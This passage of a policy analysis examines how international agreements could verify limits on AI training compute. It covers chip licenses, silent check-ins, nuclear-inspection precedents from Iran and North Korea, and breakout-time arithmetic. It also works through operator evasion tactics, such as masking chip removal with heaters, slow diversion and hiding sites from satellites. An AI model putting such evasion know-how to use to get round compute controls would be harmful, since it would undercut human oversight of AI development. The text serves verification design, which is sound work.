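Another proposal is for licenses that control whether individual chips may run to accept a signature from any one of several major states. A chip would then stop only if every state on the list refused to sign. This would work against a smuggler or a terrorist group that none of the states wanted to help. It wouldn't restrain the states themselves, because each could license its own forbidden work.

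Two rivals could try a two-of-three scheme with a neutral third signer, so that neither rival could cut off the other or license itself on its own. The neutral party would decide every dispute, so it would be an obvious target for pressure, bribes and hackers. Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find or create a body that all the major powers trusted with such authority.

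Supporters of licensing argue that states could benefit from this vulnerability. O'Gara and colleagues expect enforceable rules to give each side more confidence that the other is complying, and so more reason to cooperate. Aarne and Petrie consider an arrangement in which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing. They wouldn't expect either to do so regularly, but the threat could help the bloc that was behind in AI persuade the other to slow down or share its technology. Licenses could also help if a state said it had lost some chips, since the parties could agree never to license those chips again. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, approvals could be automatic in normal times, with refusals reserved for periods of high risk.

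The objections are stronger when the authorizer is a rival. Ansari thinks many states would find a concentrated power to disable chips unacceptable because of the leverage it would create, and rates the idea as politically speculative. The worry extends beyond China. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman argues that tracking mechanisms in American chips would turn kill switches from an internet rumor into a real threat for the European Union.

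Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than one enforced by the chips. If one side cheated under a verification agreement, the other could immediately drop the limits too. If the chips enforced the limits, a state that had secretly learned to break the lock would gain a lead while its rival was still trying to unlock its own chips. Enforcement would be better only if a short violation could do catastrophic damage before anyone responded, and they don't currently find it plausible that this could happen within hours.

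The parties would also need a way to prove who had caused a missed renewal. If a site's licenses ran out during a political crisis, the authorizer could say it never received the requests, and the operator could say it sent them. A signed license proves that the authorizer issued it, but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that proving someone did not sign would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the key. A simpler option would be for operators to send their requests through several independent relays that record the time and pass them on. If the relays had delivered the requests and no license came back, the authorizer would have to explain why.

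A planned US bill might test whether buyers of American chips would accept an American authorizer. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, plans to introduce the stricter bill next year, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The bill would require licenses to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its license before connecting. If it covered exports, foreign buyers would have to depend on American renewals or look for other chips.

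## Investigating silence and deciding what it proves

When chips stay silent past their grace period, the verifier has to find out why and then decide what it can claim in public. Accusing an honest operator may wreck the agreement, but taking too long gives a dishonest one time to train a model or hide the chips. Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for decades. In Iran and North Korea, they learned almost at once that they could no longer track the material they were monitoring, but governments took months or years to respond.

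### From the first question to a formal finding

Suppose 400 of the 5,000 chips at a site miss their check-in at noon on Monday and are still silent when the grace period ends at midnight. The other 4,600 check in normally. No treaty or regulation yet specifies what should happen next, but a verifier could work through the steps below and stop once it can confirm an explanation for every silent chip.

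| Step | What it adds | How long it may take |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the operator for an explanation | A specific story that the verifier can test | 1 to 3 days |
| Compare independent signs | Whether the site has power and a connection, and whether the chips seem to be running | Hours to a few days, while the operator prepares its answer |
| Demand a video or physical count | Which of the silent chips the operator can produce | 1 to 3 days |
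| Inspect | Whether those chips are genuine and intact | Several days, including travel |
| Make a formal finding | An official conclusion that governments can act on | Weeks to more than a year |

The operator's explanation should list the silent chips by serial number, name the cause and say when service will resume. If the operator blames a failed network switch, it has to say which one, so the verifier can check whether the silent chips are the ones connected to it. The verifier should also order the operator to keep its camera footage, repair records and network logs, because many companies delete these on a schedule.

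Meanwhile, the verifier can look for signs that don't depend on the operator's word. The 4,600 chips that still answer show that the site's outside connection works. Chips in the same server usually have direct links to one another, so a chip that still answers may be able to report that a silent one is running. If the whole site were silent, public records of internet routes would show whether its network addresses had disappeared, and other customers on the same cable could say whether they had lost service too.

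Power use helps show whether silent chips are still running. At 700 watts each, 400 H100s draw 280 kilowatts, or 8 percent of what all 5,000 use. If the site's consumption hasn't fallen, the silent chips are probably running but can't reach the verifier. If it has fallen by 8 percent, they may be broken, switched off or gone. But an operator could hide a removal by plugging in heaters that draw the same 280 kilowatts.

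Under a limit on training, a silent site that keeps using electricity is the more worrying case. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 5,000 H100s would take about 2.3 days to complete a banned training run and would use roughly 190 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling. If a trustworthy meter shows that the site used only 20 megawatt-hours, the verifier can rule out a run of that size on those chips. If it shows 190, the chips may have trained a model or served customers. Ansari notes that power data alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for such a test.

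Satellites can do a cruder version of this test without the operator's permission. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider infrared images particularly promising for finding hidden data centers because the heat is hard to mask, though they add that an operator could try to hide it by putting the chips underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water. An infrared image might show whether a silent site's cooling plant was still running, but a change of 8 percent would probably be too small to see.

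Ordinary satellite photographs can show that something is moving but rarely what it is. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The agency couldn't tell from the pictures what the vehicles were doing, so it asked Iran for access.

Counting the silent chips is the first step that shows which ones are still there. The operator shows each one on live video while following unpredictable instructions. At ten seconds per chip, 400 chips take a little over an hour. Chips that still work can also sign a nonce over a temporary connection, but for a dead chip, the video shows only a label.

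An inspector can open servers, examine the chips for tampering and compare them with factory records. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a state would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of an official call. During those hours, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the state requesting the inspection and the state hosting it would have to approve the team.

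Two other rules in the draft would limit such inspections. Each country would have to accept at most 20 a year. In the invented example of 100 sites with 50 day-long innocent outages a year, a verifier that sent inspectors to every outage would use up its 20 inspections in about five months, so steps short of inspection have to resolve most cases. The treaty's Executive Council would also have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could apparently block inspections of their own sites, just as they could block power-off orders.

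### Unaccounted for, diverted or in breach

Suppose the inspectors find that a network switch failed and cut off 385 of the 400 chips. All 385 sign correctly, but the other 15 are missing.

The verifier can say with confidence that the 15 chips are unaccounted for, which means only that the operator can't produce them or prove they were destroyed. The operator can't account for them just by saying that they broke and a technician threw them away. In Scher and colleagues' draft, a broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction.

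Diversion is a stronger claim, because it means somebody has moved the chips to a forbidden place or user, or used them for a forbidden purpose. An empty slot doesn't prove it. An employee may have stolen the chips, a clerk may have registered chips that never arrived, or the operator may have moved the chips to a secret project. The verifier needs positive evidence, such as a payment, a witness or a missing chip that turns up abroad.

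Whether the state has broken its promise depends on what it promised. If an employee stole the chips and the government reported the theft and opened the site, it may have met all its obligations. A government can also break its promise while every chip is in its rack, by refusing to let anyone count them. In January 2023, the US State Department found Russia in breach of New START, a treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, because Russia had refused inspections. It didn't establish that Russia had exceeded the treaty's limits on weapons. (Under export controls, the question is usually whether a company broke the conditions of its license.)

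The IAEA words its findings carefully to distinguish these claims. In its November 2026 report on Iran, it said it could not conclude that there had been no diversion. The Iranian news site Tabnak, which published the report in Persian, pointed out that this doesn't prove Iran diverted anything toward weapons. A chip verifier should word its findings with the same care, because a rival government may treat a statement that chips can't be found as a finding that they were taken.

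### Making silence a breach in itself

If the verifier had to prove diversion before anyone could act, a cheating operator could say nothing, because most of the evidence would be inside a building it controls. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists the uneven burden of proving a negative among the main challenges of AI agreements.

An agreement can avoid the problem by defining a breach in terms of things the verifier can observe. The numbers in this example are only illustrations:

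1. The operator reports any chip that is silent for more than 24 hours and gives the cause within three days.
2. Within 14 days, it reconnects the chip, presents it for a physical check or hands over its remains.
3. If it does none of these, the chip counts as unaccounted for.
4. If more than ten chips at a site are unaccounted for, or the state keeps inspectors out for more than 24 hours after a formal request, the state is in breach, whatever has happened to the chips.

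Similar rules already exist. Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement lets the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors act when the agency can't verify that nuclear material hasn't been diverted. The Board made that finding on June 12, 2025. In October 2022, BIS adopted a comparable policy for export controls, which didn't require it to show that a buyer had misused anything. If a foreign government prevented a check on a buyer for 60 days, BIS would put the buyer on a list that makes trade harder, and after another 60 days it would start moving the buyer to a stricter list.

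Critics could object that such a rule punishes accidents. An earthquake, a cable cut by a ship's anchor, or an enemy attack can silence a site for weeks. Iran makes this argument in Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), where a foreign ministry spokesman blames its alleged non-compliance on American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

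But the rule holds the state responsible for what it does after the accident. A government can't always prevent a cable from breaking, but it can report the break and let inspectors drive to the site and count the chips. Iran's safeguards agreement similarly doesn't hold Iran responsible for the damage, but according to the IAEA it required Iran to report on the damaged facilities and their uranium "without delay".

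This reply is convincing for cables and fires but weaker for wars. The IAEA withdrew its own inspectors in June 2025 because Iran wasn't safe. The attacks also don't fully explain the silence, because 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities were not damaged that month. Three of the 13 are units of the Bushehr power plant, and as of its June 2026 report, the agency had no recent information about the other ten.

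A state may also fear that inspections will help its enemies. Israel began bombing Iran the day after the Board's finding in June 2025. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that Iran has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as a cover for military strikes. An agreement on AI chips should therefore pause the deadlines for access if another member has attacked the site, while still counting the chips as unaccounted for. The first penalties should be mild and automatic, such as a halt to new chip deliveries, so that a finding doesn't look like a step toward war.

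### Why a returning signal doesn't close the gap

Nuclear inspectors use the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record of an item since they last measured it. If an inspector weighs a container of uranium and seals it, a colleague who checks it a year later can rely on that measurement if the seal is intact, but has to measure again if it is broken.

A new measurement shows what is in the container now, but not whether somebody took out some uranium, used it and put it back, or swapped it for uranium from a secret source. Inspectors may be able to find that out from other records, but only if those records cover the gap and the state couldn't have altered them.

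If a chip has been absent long enough for tampering, a correctly signed nonce does not rule out tampering or misuse. The signature would still be valid if it came from a copied key, if someone had altered the hardware, or if someone had used the chip to train a model and then erased every trace.

Other evidence can sometimes show what happened while a chip was silent. If a camera that the operator can't control shows that nobody touched the rack, the key is probably safe. If a trustworthy meter shows that the server had no power, the chip did no work.

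### Iran after the cameras stopped

Iran shows how a small gap in monitoring can grow until nobody can repair it. In February 2021, it stopped allowing much of the extra monitoring it had accepted under its 2015 nuclear deal. Some cameras kept recording, but Iran held on to the footage. Later that year, the IAEA said its confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge had declined significantly, according to a passage quoted by Crisis Group, a conflict research organization.

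In June 2022, Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras after criticism from the Board. The agency knew immediately because Iran told it. On June 9, its director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that within three or four weeks the agency would no longer be able to reconstruct the record. The Board passed another critical resolution that November but didn't refer the matter to the UN Security Council. In June 2026, the agency still couldn't say how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) Iran had, because it had lost access to the workshops that make them in February 2021. Regaining access would not let inspectors count the centrifuges that had already left the workshops.

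The second loss was more sudden. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times. The table lists the main dates since then, mostly from IAEA reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 13, 2025 | Israel attacks. The agency stops its inspections. |
| July 2, 2025 | Iran's president signs a law that suspends cooperation. |
| September 9, 2025 | Iran and the agency agree in Cairo on how to resume inspections. |
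| November 20, 2025 | The Board asks for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges. Iran cancels the Cairo agreement the same day. |
| February 2, 2026 | Iran calls normal inspections legally untenable and impracticable. |
| February 28, 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again, and the agency stops its remaining work. |
| June 1–3, 2026 | Inspectors visit the Bushehr nuclear power plant. |
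| September 9, 2026 | The Board reports Iran to the Security Council. |

The agency noticed the problem at once. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that Grossi informed the Board and the Security Council on June 13, the day the attacks began. The damage looked reversible for a while. The IAEA (2025) told the Board on November 19 that inspectors had returned and visited many of the undamaged sites, but the Cairo agreement collapsed a day later.

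Formal action was much slower. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* explains that the June 2025 finding of non-compliance concerned older questions about uranium traces at undeclared sites. The Board needed a second resolution to report Iran to the Security Council for that breach, and passed it 15 months later by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against it, and either could veto action in the Council.

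The strongest measure came from the "snapback" clause in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, under which UN sanctions returned 30 days after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Because the sanctions returned by default, no permanent member could use its veto to block them, and any one could veto a resolution to extend the relief. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September, though Russia and China disputed the legality. An agreement on AI chips could similarly make penalties for long silence start automatically unless the members agreed to stop them.

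The sanctions didn't restore the inspectors' access. On November 13, 2026, the agency reported that it still couldn't verify the state or location of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. By an IAEA measure, that would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors had visited Bushehr in September, but no other site. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, an Iranian deputy foreign minister said that month that inspectors could return to the damaged facilities only after the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions were met.

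### North Korea in 2002 and 2009

North Korea gave notice before it ended the monitoring. On December 12, 2002, it said it would restart its frozen reactor at Yongbyon and asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras. About ten days later, it began cutting the seals and disabling the cameras itself. The site held about 8,000 used fuel rods, from which North Korea could extract plutonium for weapons.

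Inspectors were still in the country, so the agency knew almost immediately. North Korea ordered them out on December 27, and they left on December 31. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on January 10, 2003. The agency's Board reported the matter to the Security Council on February 12, about seven weeks after the first seals were broken. The Council expressed concern but imposed no sanctions at the time. It imposed broad sanctions in October 2006, within a week of a North Korean nuclear weapon test.

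Inspectors returned in July 2007 to monitor a new shutdown of the reactor. On April 14, 2009, after the Council had condemned a North Korean rocket launch, North Korea again told them to leave. They removed their seals, switched off their cameras and left within two days. North Korea tested a second weapon on May 25, and the Council tightened its sanctions on June 12. Since the inspectors left, the agency has relied mainly on satellite images and other outside information.

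In each of these cases, the state announced what it was doing, or bombs made it obvious, and other governments still couldn't agree on a response in time. More frequent check-ins wouldn't have helped. For a chip agreement, settling the consequences of silence beforehand may matter more than cutting the check-in interval from a day to an hour.

### Readmitting a chip that was silent

The verifier also needs a way to let honest chips back in. If the chip's absence was too short for tampering, it can return automatically, apart from any questions about the work it did. After a longer absence, readmission could go like this:

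1. The verifier suspends the chip's old key and stops any license renewals for it.
2. An inspector checks the chip's package, seals and circuit board, and compares them with the factory's records.
3. Technicians reinstall approved firmware while the inspector watches.
4. The chip generates a new device key. The verifier records the new public key and permanently rejects the old one.
5. The verifier starts a new record for the chip and notes the gap in it, instead of joining the two records as if nothing had happened.

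The verifier should check the circuit that protects a chip's key before issuing a new key, because the new key is of little use if someone has altered that circuit. Some chips may have a key that the manufacturer burned in permanently. The verifier could pair such a chip with a sealed second processor that has its own key, or exclude the chip.

Under a limit on training, the verifier also has to decide how much work to assume a chip did while it was silent. The cautious choice is to assume that it ran at full speed. For example, 400 chips silent for two and a half days add up to 1,000 chip-days. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, they could have done about 8.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. That is less than a tenth of a banned run, but more than eight times the level above which the draft treaty requires inspectors to approve a run before it starts. The verifier could subtract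 this amount from the operator's future allowance unless meter readings proved that the chips were idle.

It makes sense to permanently exclude a chip if it shows signs of tampering, its key has appeared in two places, or nobody can check it properly. The owner should then have to destroy it under supervision, since an excluded chip can still compute. An honest owner could receive a replacement, but the verifier shouldn't replace a chip that its owner altered.

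A whole site is harder to readmit. If each of 5,000 chips takes ten minutes to inspect, ten inspectors working eight hours a day need more than ten days. They could start with the largest servers and allow each group back into service as they cleared it. Grossi has suggested a gradual return for Iran too. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* quotes the agency's hope that "incremental steps" could lead back to normal inspections. A gradual return lets both sides rebuild trust, but the verifier should give full credit only for the sites it has checked.

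### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The history of nuclear inspections that states accept is fairly encouraging. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no known major failure in the strongest systems that countries had widely adopted, though those systems had faced only a few serious attempts to cheat. Weaker early versions repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments can strengthen quickly.

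But computing leaves no material for inspectors to weigh. Uranium work can leave particles that they find years later, and such traces led to the 2025 finding against Iran. A chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that hasn't, and an operator can erase the logs. Harack and colleagues conclude that states can observe the broad shape of one another's computing infrastructure from outside, but can't reliably learn in detail what the chips are doing. They expect that about five years of serious work could make agreements on data center computing verifiable, mainly through special hardware installed there.

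Recovering missing chips is also less useful than recovering missing uranium. A state that returns all its missing uranium can no longer use it for a bomb, but a state that returns all its missing chips can keep the model they trained and send copies to many places. An inspector who confirmed that every chip was back would still have to worry about what the chips had produced during the silence, and might have no way to find the model file.

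In other ways, chips are easier to account for than uranium. Inspectors have to estimate part of a uranium stock from operating records. Of Iran's 440.9 kg, the IAEA had verified 432.9 kg before the attacks. Chips are separate items, each with its own serial number and key, so a complete inspection can count them exactly. A few chips that a verifier never finds will also gradually matter less, because Scher and colleagues put the life of an AI chip at only a few years, while enriched uranium from 2025 will still be usable in a weapon decades later.

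## Estimating how soon a breakout would be noticed

A check-in agreement sets most of the delay before anyone notices a breakout, so negotiators can calculate that delay in advance. In the worst case, the operator starts just after a check-in, and

notice time = check-in interval + grace period + time to confirm.

Suppose 100,000 chips at one site check in every day at noon. The verifier allows three days' grace, and inspectors then need seven days to reach the site and confirm that something is wrong. Just after the check-in on a Monday, the operator cuts the connection and starts a forbidden training run. The chips miss their check-in on Tuesday, and the grace period ends on Friday. The inspectors report the following Friday, 11 days after the run began.

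Governments then have to decide on a response and carry it out. If that takes another 14 days, the operator will have had 25 days in all. Two weeks would be quick compared with the seven weeks the IAEA's Board took just to report North Korea to the Security Council.

More frequent check-ins would do little to shorten the 11 days, because the interval between check-ins accounts for only one of them. Hourly check-ins would save 23 hours. Sending inspectors at the first missed check-in, instead of after the grace period, would save three days, though inspectors would usually find only a broken cable. Faster inspections would save the most time. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. If they could confirm a breakout in two days instead of seven, the notice time would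 fall from 11 days to six.

### What the chips could compute meanwhile

An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. In a large training job it might achieve 40 percent of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The output of one chip in a day is then

10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations.

A site with 100,000 chips does about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations a day. That comes to 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> in the 11 days before the inspectors report and 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 25 days. With 10,000 chips, each total is a tenth as large.

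The table compares these speeds with some known models and proposed limits. OpenAI hasn't published the figure for GPT-4, so the table uses a common outside estimate. The highest proposed limit comes from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Four of them would make training illegal above a certain total, ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup>.

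| Training run | Operations | Time on 100,000 chips | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> | 7 hours | 2.9 days |
| gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.4 days | 14 days |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5.8 days | 58 days |
| Largest published estimate for a 2025 model | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 145 days | 4 years |
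| Highest proposed limit | 10<sup>27</sup> | 289 days | 8 years |

In 11 days, the larger site could do almost two training runs the size of GPT-4's, but only about 8 percent of the largest run estimated for 2025. The smaller site could do about a fifth of a GPT-4 run, which is still nearly four times the limit in the draft treaty.

The choice of limit therefore matters much more than the choice of interval. No practical check-in schedule can protect a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> at a site that reaches it in seven hours, because inspectors would still be travelling when the site crossed it. With a limit of 10<sup>27</sup>, the verifier could use weekly check-ins and still have most of a year to respond.

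These times may overstate how long the verifier has. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilization and a less precise number format, in which an H100 works about twice as fast. Under those assumptions, every run in the table would take about 60 percent less time. Newer chips are faster still. With better training methods, 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would now produce a more capable model than GPT-4.

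### What a six-day license changes

Suppose each chip in the example also has a license that stops it six days after its last renewal. The operator cuts the connection on Monday and the chips stop on Sunday, two days after the grace period ends and five days before the inspectors report. Governments no longer have to act quickly to stop the run, as long as the operator hasn't broken the lock.

By then, 100,000 chips have done about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, slightly more than it took to train GPT-4. Ten thousand chips have done about 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>, twice the limit in the draft treaty. So the license cuts the total by about three-quarters compared with a response after 25 days, but it doesn't prevent a substantial training run.

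To stay under the draft treaty's limit, a site with 100,000 chips would need licenses that expire in less than seven hours, and a site with 10,000 would need licenses that expire in less than 2.9 days. At the larger site, a network fault lasting an afternoon would stop every chip. It might be more practical to give large sites short licenses and several backup connections, and let small sites keep longer licenses.

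### An open seizure

The verifier notices much sooner when a government takes over a site openly. If all 100,000 chips stop checking in at once and soldiers turn the inspectors back at the gate, the verifier can tell something is wrong without counting chips. The notice time might be a day or two instead of 11 days. Nearly all of the delay is then political, and the chips keep working during that delay unless their licenses expire.

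A state that seizes a working site also doesn't have to build one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers how much notice a state should have to give before withdrawing from an agreement, partly by asking how quickly an outsider could build a data center and catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months. In that time, the seized site's 100,000 chips could do about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, most of the computation estimated for the largest training run of 2025.

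### A slow removal

An operator that removes a few chips at a time may never trigger an alarm for the whole site. Suppose it removes 27 a day, claims that they have failed, and puts them to work at a hidden site the same day. After about 46 days, the hidden site would have about 1,250 chips, and together they would have performed 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Matching the computation used to train GPT-4 would take almost seven months from the first removal.

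The notice-time sum applies to each removed chip, but one missing chip rarely justifies an inspection. The verifier is more likely to notice when the operator fails to hand over the dead chips. If the operator had seven days to hand them over and an inspection exposed the removals seven days later, the stolen chips would have done less than a tenth of the work needed to reach the draft treaty's limit. With six-day licenses, no more than about 160 removed chips could work at any one time, so reaching the limit would take about six months.

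The IAEA makes a similar distinction in its 2022 safeguards glossary. An abrupt diversion removes enough material for a weapon at once, and inspectors look for it with checks between the main inventories. A protracted diversion removes material in many small amounts, and inspectors look for it by comparing what a plant should have with what it does have. A chip verifier would similarly need fast alarms for whole sites and long-term accounting for single chips.

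For an export regulator, 11 days is too long to stop smuggled chips at the border, because a smuggler can fly them out of the country in a day. The verifier can still find out who sold the chips, and an unbroken license lock would limit what the buyer could do with them.

### Forbidden work on chips that keep checking in

A careful operator could start a forbidden run in the declared building while every chip kept checking in. No check-ins would be missed, so the verifier would have to inspect what the chips were computing to detect the run.

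The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lists possible methods that include measuring power and network traffic, and repeating declared jobs to see whether they give the declared results. The notice-time sum still applies, with the time between these checks as its first term. If inspectors examine the site's work once a month, need seven days to confirm a violation, and never miss one, they would confirm a violation within 37 days at worst. In that time, 100,000 chips could do about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, enough for more than six training runs the size of GPT-4's. Continuous monitoring, which the draft calls for, would shorten this time considerably if it could reliably distinguish forbidden training from permitted work.

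The draft also lets the technical body limit how fast chips exchange data. Chips in a large training run exchange huge amounts of data, while many copies of a finished model can run almost independently, so a limit could make a forbidden training run take much longer without slowing most permitted work.

### Running or fine-tuning an existing model

All of these times are for training a model from scratch. An operator that already has a dangerous model can start using it almost immediately.

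A common rule of thumb explains the difference. Training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and each token of training text, where a token is a word or part of one. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs

6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

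Writing a 500-token page with the finished model takes only 10<sup>14</sup> operations, because the model handles a few hundred or thousand tokens at a time instead of the trillions used in training.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further for a particular purpose, also takes much less computation than starting over because the model keeps what it has learned. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 billion tokens takes a thousandth of the original computation. A cluster of 100 chips would need almost five years to train the model and less than two days to fine-tune it.

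Scher and colleagues partly account for this with a lower limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for further training of models that existed before the agreement. The example site with 100,000 chips would reach that limit in about 42 minutes, and even 100 chips would reach it in a month.

Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. A group that stole a few chips and copied a model file could have it working before the next daily check-in. If the model could do AI research, the group could use it to develop better models with less computing power. Barnett therefore argues that restricting training is far easier than controlling a dangerous model once it exists. Check-ins can give governments time to interrupt a training run, but almost none to stop someone from using a model they already have.

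### How the IAEA sets its deadlines

The IAEA sets a target for how quickly it should notice missing nuclear material. According to its 2001 glossary, it bases this target on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Material | Conversion time | Target for noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
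| The same, in other unused forms | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

As a deliberate worst case, the agency assumes that the state has already built every plant it needs, tested the process with substitute materials and made the other parts of the bomb. Stealing the material is then the last step before conversion, so the agency concludes that its detection time should roughly match the conversion time. It allows longer detection targets for states where it has found no sign of secret nuclear material or activities.

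The match isn't exact, because someone who stole plutonium metal could have bomb parts ready about three weeks before the one-month target expired. Conversion times leave out transport and final assembly, which gives inspectors some extra time, but the target for metal still looks like a compromise between what is safe and how often inspectors can visit.

For chips, the same reasoning would assume that the operator has already collected the training data and tested the software, so the conversion time is the length of the training run. The site with 100,000 chips could finish a run the size of GPT-4's in 5.8 days, so noticing the breakout after 11 days would be too late. The site with 10,000 chips would need 58 days, which is longer than the 25 days it takes to notice the breakout and respond.

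A verifier could use this to limit how many chips each site has. If noticing and responding takes 25 days, a site would need about 23,000 chips to finish a GPT-4 training run in that time, or about 1,200 to reach the draft treaty's limit. Capping sites at these sizes would work only if a state couldn't break out at several sites at once and combine their work.

A check can also miss a forbidden run. The IAEA plans its material checks to have a 90 percent chance of detection where it wants high assurance and 20 percent where it accepts low assurance. If a monthly check of a data center's work had a 20 percent chance of exposing a forbidden run, the verifier would have about even odds of catching it within three months. By then, 100,000 chips could have done about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

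### Notice time and breakout time

Notice time is different from breakout time, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines as how long an actor would need to do particular prohibited AI activities. An agreement gives its members time to stop a breakout only if

notice time + time to decide and act < breakout time.

The breakout time depends on which activity the agreement is trying to prevent. Scher and colleagues use "breakout" only for an attempt to create superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, before anyone else can stop it. Nobody knows how much computation that would take, so nobody can calculate the breakout time in this sense.

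They deal with this uncertainty by setting their training limit below the level at which they expect models to become dangerous. A site that passed the limit in seven hours would have broken the treaty, but it probably wouldn't have built anything catastrophic. The further training needed to reach the dangerous level gives the verifier extra time, though no one can say how much.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that leaving so many AI chips in existence could make the breakout time too short. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The draft treaty keeps the chips because they are useful for permitted work, but it allows a cap on yearly production so that no member can build up enough spare capacity for a quick breakout. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce the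 rules would be enough, though Iran and North Korea are reasons to doubt that governments would have that will.

### Chips outside the register

The notice-time sum only works for enrolled chips, because a chip that the verifier has never recorded can't miss a check-in. There may be a great many unrecorded chips. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten cited figures from the research institute Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The rest belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

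Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Those chips are probably scattered among many owners. But if one state had secretly gathered a tenth of them, it would have the 100,000 chips in the worked example, and no missed check-in would reveal their use because they weren't expected to check in.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't necessarily reveal where it is, either. Epoch's catalog of large data centers covered sites with only 15 percent of the chips, though Epoch didn't look for small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100s. In one test, image-recognition software found every data center above that size and missed all four below it.

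| Size of hidden site | What the cooling looks like from outside | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Time to match GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | A large plant, unusual for such a small building | 2.9 days | 58 days |
| 1,000 H100s | Air-cooled units like those at a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 19 months |
| 100 H100s | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container | 9.5 months | 16 years |

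This evidence is thin, because the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single public analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and a careful operator may be able to hide larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult.

Nuclear inspectors had the same blind spot. Baker describes how Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, because inspectors concentrated on declared sites. The discovery led governments to strengthen inspections greatly. Every program the early inspections missed was abandoned or discovered before it produced a weapon, but those programs took years, while a hidden site with 10,000 chips could match GPT-4 in two months.

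The draft treaty would give states 120 days to find their larger clusters, move them to declared sites and register them. A state that wanted to cheat would do best to hide its chips before the deadline, since it would have to explain the disappearance of any chip it had registered.

### Falling compute needs

Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year as developers find more efficient methods. At the slow end, the 10,000-chip site that now needs 58 days to train a model like GPT-4 would need about 19 days a year from now. After about nine months of progress at that rate, the operator could finish within the 25 days for noticing and responding, and after about 18 months, within the 11 days for noticing alone. At the fast end, the run would take about a day after one year.

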